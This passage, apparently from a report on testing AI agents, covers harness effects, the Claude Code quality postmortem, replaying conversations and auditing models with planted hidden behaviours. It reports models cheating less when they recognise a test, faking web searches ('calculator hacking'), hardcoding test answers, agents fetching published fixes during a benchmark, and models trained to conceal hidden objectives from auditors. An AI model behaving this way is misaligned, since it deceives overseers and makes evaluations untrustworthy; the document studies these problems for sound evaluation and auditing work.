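Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

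V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction) / h)

where V is variance and h is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, a test in one harness can never exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has. Four harnesses raise the limit to 0.8. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

The harness can change how models rank on safety as well as ability. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules in five harnesses. Average compliance across the models differed by only 4.8 points between harnesses. But Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model in a harness with a reviewing step (93.6%) and the least compliant in one where it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The models' confidence intervals overlap, so their ranks are uncertain, but the fall in Qwen's score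 was statistically significant.

### Running a fair comparison

The shop should first decide whether it wants to choose a finished agent or a model. To choose an agent, it can test the pairs of model and harness it could buy, each in its normal configuration. To compare models, it can run them all in one harness, though the ranking may not hold in other harnesses. A better design runs every model in every harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider two models in two harnesses the minimum.

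Whichever design a test uses, its report should describe the harness as well as the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "harness card" that covers the running environment and its limits, tools, context handling, retry rules, logging, output checks, and permissions. The card should also give the harness's exact version, because developers update popular harnesses very often and an update can make a coding product worse without any change to the model.

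The tester should then give every pair the same tasks, time limit and network access. Network access is easy to overlook. In Liu and Han's early runs, which had web access, DeepSeek and Qwen downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. A harness with better web tools might have won just by finding the answers faster. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all connections except the one to the model.

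Every pair of model and harness needs at least one identical rerun, and preferably several. To compare two harnesses, the tester averages each task's results over the runs in each harness, subtracts one average from the other, and averages these differences over all tasks. This removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. If the gap between harnesses is no larger than the gap between reruns, the tester shouldn't report that either harness is better.

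Cost needs a separate comparison that includes failed attempts. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be chance. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. The cost depends on the length of the fixed instructions, how much history the harness keeps and the number of steps, so the harness with the shortest instructions isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

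Finally, someone has to read the logs of failed runs. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping separate records of whether a run ended normally with something to grade and whether it solved the task. Suppose one agent finishes 80% of its runs and solves 75% of those, while another finishes every run and solves 60%. If unfinished runs count as failures, both score 60%. A longer time limit or better handling of cut-off responses might improve the first agent's score a lot, but wouldn't help the second.

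Logs can also reveal faults in the test. Dan and colleagues found 13 attempts that failed because Pi or OpenCode had led the agent to build part of the software with one version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. On ShellBench's restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, which would have satisfied a user who only wanted somewhere to eat. Only 220 passed, mostly because the agents didn't name every file that the grader required.

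## Using records of real use to find faults and design tests

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, that left many users with worse results from the same models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April, credits users with exposing the faults, which Anthropic's own tests had missed. The API was unaffected, so neither benchmarks run through it nor statistical checks for a changed endpoint would have detected the faults.

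| Change | In effect | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April | Those on the default setting with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Those left idle for over an hour, with the same two models |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Those with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7 |

Because the changes affected different people at different times, the complaints seemed to describe a vague, general decline. Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

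### How each change did its damage

Claude Code sends the API a setting that controls how much effort the model puts into reasoning. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its internal tests had shown that medium gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Most users stayed on medium even after the company added notices explaining how to change the setting.

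The second change affected the conversation history, where Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning so that the model can later refer to its reasons for an edit. Anthropic's servers also cache recently processed text and discard it after a period of inactivity, so when a user returns after an hour, the servers have to process the whole history again. To make this cheaper and faster, Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session.

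Suppose a developer returns from lunch and asks Claude Code to keep working on the shop's double refunds. Claude Code finds that a retry is causing them and edits one file. On the next turn it still has the edit but not its reasoning for it, so it may investigate the same retry again or undo its own fix. Repeatedly deleting the reasoning also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

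This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Some people normally work in these idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated spending more time prompting in them than in new ones. Anthropic could have measured how common this was from usage logs before deciding what to test.

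The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations than before and ran more ablations, tests in which it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

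A drop this small is easy to miss. If the drop was three percentage points, and 13% of tasks change their outcome between runs, as in Liu and Han's reruns of coding agents, a test would need about 1,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing many prompt lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance, though a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation here. Anthropic says this instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes. Tests that remove one line at a time can miss this kind of fault.

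Other prompt faults become obvious within hours. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic and other extremist replies. In a statement on 12 July, xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the code around the bot, and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. xAI used ablations to find the instructions responsible. One was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another was to reflect the tone of the post being answered. The second is harmless when the post is polite, so a test with only polite questions would probably have missed the problem. A tester would have needed posts like those Grok really receives.

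### What a user's own records showed

Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer, so outsiders can look for faults too. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 of these records from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the same audit to Stella Laurenzo.

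| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These symptoms match Anthropic's three causes, closely in InfoQ's view, but the timing mostly doesn't fit. File reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. They fell further, to around 2, in the weeks after that change. The records cover only about a week of the reasoning bug and none of the length limit.

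Something else must explain what happened in February. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code had also started letting the model decide how long to think.

The user's work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to sometimes ten or more in March, across more projects. API requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The published percentages imply that the first period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the other two. Part of the decline may therefore come from comparing a few carefully supervised tasks with many less supervised ones.

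The audit's most serious claim is that Anthropic secretly reduced the model's reasoning. From 12 March, the session files no longer contained any reasoning text. But each block of reasoning had a signature, and its length correlated closely (0.97) with the length of the reasoning where both were visible. From the signature lengths, benvanik estimated that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February and 600 after 12 March.

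Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning affects only the display, not how much the model thinks. The audit's author answered that the reduction persisted even at maximum effort with the February change switched off, and blamed limits that varied with the load on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic had confirmed the lower default to Axios, in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), but denied any connection to a shortage of computing power. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because only Anthropic has the full reasoning.

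The audit also contains errors that would be easy to fix. It reports that a script for catching the agent's excuses and early stops was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. The user wrote the script's phrases in response to particular incidents, so it may not have been triggered earlier only because it didn't exist yet.

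A user who wants better evidence could save a few dozen ordinary tasks and rerun them after each product update. Using the same tasks would rule out different work as the cause of a change in the results. Some of the saved sessions should include an hour's pause. The records should also list which model handled each step. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code passes subtasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expect, which only detailed logs reveal.

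### Studying logs without reading conversations

A company with millions of users can't read every conversation, and it has promised many of those users privacy. Anthropic therefore developed a tool called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, which groups conversations by topic without anyone having to read them.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial of the tool with three outside research groups. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wants. Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the tool groups the answers into categories. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

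Using a model to label conversations works well for common topics but less well for rare faults. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a mistaken refund, and the model catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 real mistakes and 999 false ones. A researcher who saw only the total would think mistaken refunds were about eleven times as common as they are.

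Researchers would normally find this out by reading some of the flagged conversations, but the tool prevents that. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. Its staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups instead tried theirs on WildChat, a collection of conversations that anyone can read. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

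The groups studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They chose their own questions and could publish results that were inconvenient for Anthropic. But Anthropic could review their work for accuracy and privacy, and it removed or altered categories that described ways around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, but they affected material that someone testing those safeguards would want.

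### How use differs between products

Company reports based on logs can still help testers choose realistic tasks. In its Economic Index report for June 2026, Anthropic (2026) combines data from the chat window and Cowork, an agent for general office work. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in those two products, compared with a single human prompt in Claude Code.

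Anthropic also had a model rate from 1 to 5 how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. About two-thirds of this came from users delegating more on the same kinds of task, and the rest from differences in what they asked for. Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among Sonnet models alone. The product therefore seems to affect how people work with Claude even when the model is similar.

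The API figures are less settled. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business API use as automated, meaning people delegated whole tasks, compared with about half of use on its website. By February 2026 the automated share of API use had dropped sharply, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. Personal use accounts for about 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork on weekdays and nearly half at weekends, and is less common through the API. The API figures cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, not those from customers who reach Claude through another company.

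A realistic test of a chat product needs long conversations in which the user corrects the model, while a test of an automated service needs complete tasks that nobody supervises. The date of the sample matters too. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a test set drawn from that week would contain far too many tax questions.

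Outsiders can't check any of these figures against the conversations. They also can't tell whether the same patterns hold for other companies' products, or reclassify the data when a company changes its categories.

### When a model recognises a test

Realistic tasks also matter because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.

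A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a different Anthropic figure, based on readings of the model's internal activity. These readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

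A small experiment on a related model gives a partial answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt included one more line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it guess. Still, if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will make it look safer than it is.

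### Replaying real conversations

Testers can make a test resemble real use by building it from records of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by replaying old conversations with a new model. They sample users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to the sampled message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The researchers later run the same checks on real traffic from the released model to see how accurate the forecast was.

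GPT-5.2 could hardly tell these replays from real conversations. The researchers showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for signs that it suspected an alignment test or was thinking about how someone would check its work.

| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | Replays | Tests for scheming | SWE-bench |
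|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning considers how someone will check the work | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities.

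The replays' forecasts are less impressive than their realism. When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66). They beat that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So replays seem useful for spotting large changes, but they add little when changes are small.

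The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any remaining difference from real traffic had to come from the replay software. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

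Tools are the hardest part to copy. If the shop replays a refund request with a new model, the refund software mustn't pay out real money. It can return the saved result, but the new model may look up a different order, for which there is no saved result. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the missing tool results in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model then compared real and simulated endings and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool results and read-only network access.

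A replay can also miss faults that depend on conditions it doesn't reproduce. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning occurred only after an hour's pause, so a replay that sent the saved text within seconds would have missed it. The main OpenAI study also excluded API traffic, business accounts and conversations with attachments. Even within ordinary ChatGPT traffic, a sample will usually miss rare, serious failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

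Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough early warning about a chat model, but the researchers haven't tested whether public conversations can be used to predict how agents behave.

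## Looking inside the model when its outputs are not enough

A model's stated reasons can leave out what drove its answer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found this in tests of hiring decisions. The researchers took 111 real résumés from IT workers, varied the names to suggest a Black or White candidate, or a man or a woman, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

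With a simple prompt, the warnings worked, and interview rates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates 6 to 9 points more often than White candidates with the same résumés. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. The models also favored women over men, though usually by less.

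When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers searched the written reasoning for any mention of race or gender and found none. They also read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had changed its decision, and again found no mention of either.

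Anyone with an API key could have found this bias by comparing interview rates, but not by reading the models' explanations. Rewording the prompt didn't reliably remove it. Karvonen and Marks reduced it by editing the models' activations, which requires white-box access.

### What the internal methods measure

A network processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers have several ways to turn activations into information a tester can use.

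| Method | What the tester gets | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one chosen property, such as whether a statement is false | Activations, and labelled examples of the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of labelled "features" that are active at each token | Activations, and an autoencoder trained on this model or a close relative |
| Logit lens | The words that a middle layer already points towards | Activations, and the weights that turn them into token scores |
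| Steering | Replies written while the tester pushes the activations in a chosen direction | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
| Activation oracle | Answers in plain language to questions about the activations | Activations, and an oracle trained to read them |

A linear probe is a very simple classifier. The UK AI Security Institute has used probes trained to separate true statements by AI models from false ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations at each token as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

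Reading activations shows at most that some information is present. A model may represent a candidate's race without using it to decide, and this is probably what happened with the simple prompts, where decisions were nearly unbiased. To find out whether the model uses the information, a tester has to change it and see whether the output changes.

### Projecting an activation onto a direction

Karvonen and Marks calculated a direction for race and another for gender, much as Gupta and colleagues did for refusal. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 4) for texts about White candidates and (1, 1) for otherwise identical texts about Black candidates. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 3), and scaling that to length 1 gives the direction u = (0.8, 0.6).

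Projecting activations onto u gives a single number, like the refusal signal. The White average projects to 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.4 and the Black average to 1.4, so the neutral midpoint b is 3.9. Suppose a new résumé produces the activations v = (3, 5). These project to 5.4, which is 1.5 above the midpoint. The researchers' edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

It subtracts 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6) from v and leaves (1.8, 4.1), which projects to exactly 3.9. Along this direction, the résumé no longer resembles either group more than the other, and everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers did this at every token and in every layer. (They also divided each difference by the usual spread of that activation, a step the example leaves out.)

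They calculated the directions from a separate set of computer-written scenarios, but the edit still worked on real résumés. It always cut the gap to under 2.5 points in all four open-weight models, and typically to under 1. It even worked when the only hint of race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Emory.

The edit slightly reduced the models' general ability. Scores on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B, with the other two models in between. A cruder edit, which set the projection to zero instead of the midpoint, stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts mostly lacked job descriptions. An employer who uses GPT-4o through an API also couldn't apply the edit.

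### Asking another model to read the activations

A tester can use a direction to answer only the question it was calculated for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, aimed to build a tool that could answer any question about a model's activations. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with extra training. The tester runs the original model on a text, saves its activations, and adds them to the oracle's activations at placeholder positions in a prompt. The rest of the prompt is a question, in ordinary language, about the saved activations.

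The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about a hidden system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to give the words just before or after the saved activations. Training took 10 hours of GPU time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another model followed instructions written in a code and never revealed them, and the oracle was right about it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of the study's four tasks, oracles matched or beat every earlier method, including black-box ones.

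An oracle that is right 21% of the time is still usually wrong, and its answers don't indicate when, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. It could also be recovering the text that produced the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) checks for this by testing whether the oracle's answers differ when identical tokens appear in different contexts, and reports a significant improvement on this check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle that doesn't mention deception is weak evidence that there is none.

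### Auditing games

Nobody has a complete list of the behaviours a commercial model has learned, so it is hard to measure how well a tool finds them. In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and other people look for it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. It might add chocolate to a recipe because its training documents had described reward models that favour chocolate. Four teams tried to find the hidden objective. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model through an API, failed. This is weak evidence about API access in general, because only one team was limited to it and the other three had the training data as well as the weights.

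The same researchers also tried two black-box methods on the model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that having the model write the user's next message revealed something about the reward-model flaws in 1.2% of samples. Having it continue a third-person description of its own odd behaviour did so in 11.4%. At that rate, twenty independent attempts have a 91% chance of producing at least one clue. An API that accepted raw text might therefore have been enough, if the fourth team had thought of the second method.

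But when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist questioning, both tricks stopped working. A sparse autoencoder had one feature that became active when the model exploited a flaw, whether by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimals or recommending films. However, the feature normally responds to technical writing, including chemistry, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

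### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on one model with one secret can't show which tools are best in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

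To plant each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some copies on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing a model that had it. They then trained the copies not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave four models for each behaviour. In their summary, they report that the stronger method cut admissions from about 9% of test prompts to 1% in the models trained on conversations, and from 51% to 2% in those trained on documents.

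An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator. It could always set system prompts and chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate (%) |
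|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Raw text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2 |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with automatic prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

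The three best tools were black-box tools with scaffolding, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, sent them all and returned the replies. The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. On models trained on documents with the milder method of hiding, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger method, they did 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone.

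Scaffolded text completion, the winning tool, worked much better on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, and its overall score of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the others. This makes sense, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to reproduce them when asked to continue plain text. On the hardest group, trained on conversations with the stronger method of hiding, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

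The comparison also favoured the scaffolded tools. The investigator could give them a hint and receive up to 100 fresh replies per call, which didn't count towards its limit of 25,000 tokens. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle always returned the same kind of analysis of 50 generic prompts, so the investigator couldn't choose a revealing text or ask the oracle its own question. AuditBench shows that these particular white-box tools performed worse than these black-box ones, but more flexible versions might do better. It also contains no clean models, so it can't show how often a tool would lead an investigator to flag one by mistake.

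### When an investigator wastes good evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without the investigator, whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the investigator's results, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator never called plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why automatic prompts made such a difference. Other tools misled it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time following these up.

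In other runs, the investigator had a good clue but couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

A more direct clue to the topic can help a lot. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this scepticism in the version trained on documents with the milder method of hiding in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the oracle. Scaffolded text completion did slightly better, with 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. But when the investigator had that model write users'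 messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tried making the same claim in its own messages.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a better investigator would probably make better use of the evidence. But human auditors face the same difficulty, because a list of active features is useful only to someone who can think of the right question to ask next.

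### Planted behaviours may be easier to find

Success in these games can predict success on real models only if planted behaviours resemble natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models showed a given quirk about equally often whichever method was used.

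The oracle's success still varied widely. One method mixed the quirk into examples that the model's developers had used late in training, which is closer to how a real model might pick up a bad habit. The oracle identified the quirk in 10.8% of its attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models. It succeeded in 16.3% of attempts on models made by distillation, which trains a clean model on replies written by one that already has the quirk. The order of the methods also changed from quirk to quirk, so a tool's score on one set of planted behaviours is a poor guide to its score on another.

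The models had only about a billion parameters, and a liking for Italian food is very different from deception. The result is still a serious problem for auditing games, because nobody knows which training method produces the most realistic secret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that narrow training can damage a model. In its example, two models each showed the cake quirk in 71% of cases, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A tool might score well on such a model by detecting the damage rather than the quirk.

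This probably makes both kinds of tool look better on AuditBench than they should. Narrow training can leave obvious traces in the activations, which helps white-box tools, and training on documents helps text completion.

### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

A better test would use behaviours that nobody planted, but then there is no known correct answer to check an explanation against. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) solved this by testing whether an explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the prompt.

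In one example, Gemma-3-27B reads a program with the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, usually treating "max" as the upper limit. To test whether the names "max" and "min" were misleading it, the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", and the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

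They automated this process. One model read replies to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picked out odd behaviour. An agent then tried 5 to 15 edits to each prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. Another model checked whether the edits supported the agent's explanation. Each investigation cost $1 to $2.

The researchers used the results to test three interpretability tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which write a description of each activation. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It did this with and without each tool.

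None of the tools helped Claude predict which edits would work. The score was how often Claude gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, using a tool changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every change was small enough to be due to chance. Models from two other companies did no better in Claude's place. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how each tool was used, but it didn't succeed.

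The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. This may be why the same tools do better in auditing games. A planted secret shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as the word "moon". Gemma's mistake, by contrast, came from two words already in the prompt, so Claude learned nothing new from seeing that they were active.

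Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas rather than proof. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, whose first three guesses included the same cause at least 60% of the time.

The test has limits. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. The researchers also selected behaviours with clear causes, and a tester who can edit the prompt can run the new version instead of predicting the result. Internal tools would be most valuable where no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic already uses them for this in its reports on new models. The tools' failure on questions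 with checkable answers is a reason to trust them less for this purpose.

The shop can use the same method on its refund bot without access to the model's internals. If the bot refuses a refund for a cracked kettle, the shop can change one detail at a time, such as the customer's name or the date of purchase, and count the refusals over 30 replies. Asking the bot for its reasons is a poor substitute. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, but another model trained on the same data predicted it just as well, so the models showed no sign of special insight into themselves.

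### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need white-box access, partly because interpretability can provide reassurance that sampling can't. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against the problem than any number of harmless replies.

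The logic is sound, but the test would rarely reassure anyone, because a capable model almost certainly represents what the user has just said. In the hiring study, for example, the researchers found clear directions for race and gender, but they couldn't tell from these alone whether a given prompt would produce a biased decision, so they had to count the decisions.

AuditBench and the experiments with edited prompts also weaken this part of the argument, because in both, current tools for reading activations added little or nothing to what a well-designed black-box test could find. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum and asks when an audit needs more. On this evidence, an auditor who wants to find a behaviour or its cause should usually start with many varied prompts and careful edits to them.

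But the "black-box" tools that performed best in AuditBench need more access than an ordinary API provides. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their chat-only set-up, which succeeded 35.5% of the time, as similar to what most APIs offer. The best tools also had to bypass the chat format, write the start of the model's reply or have the model speak as the user. A provider can block all three without hiding anything that people normally call internal.

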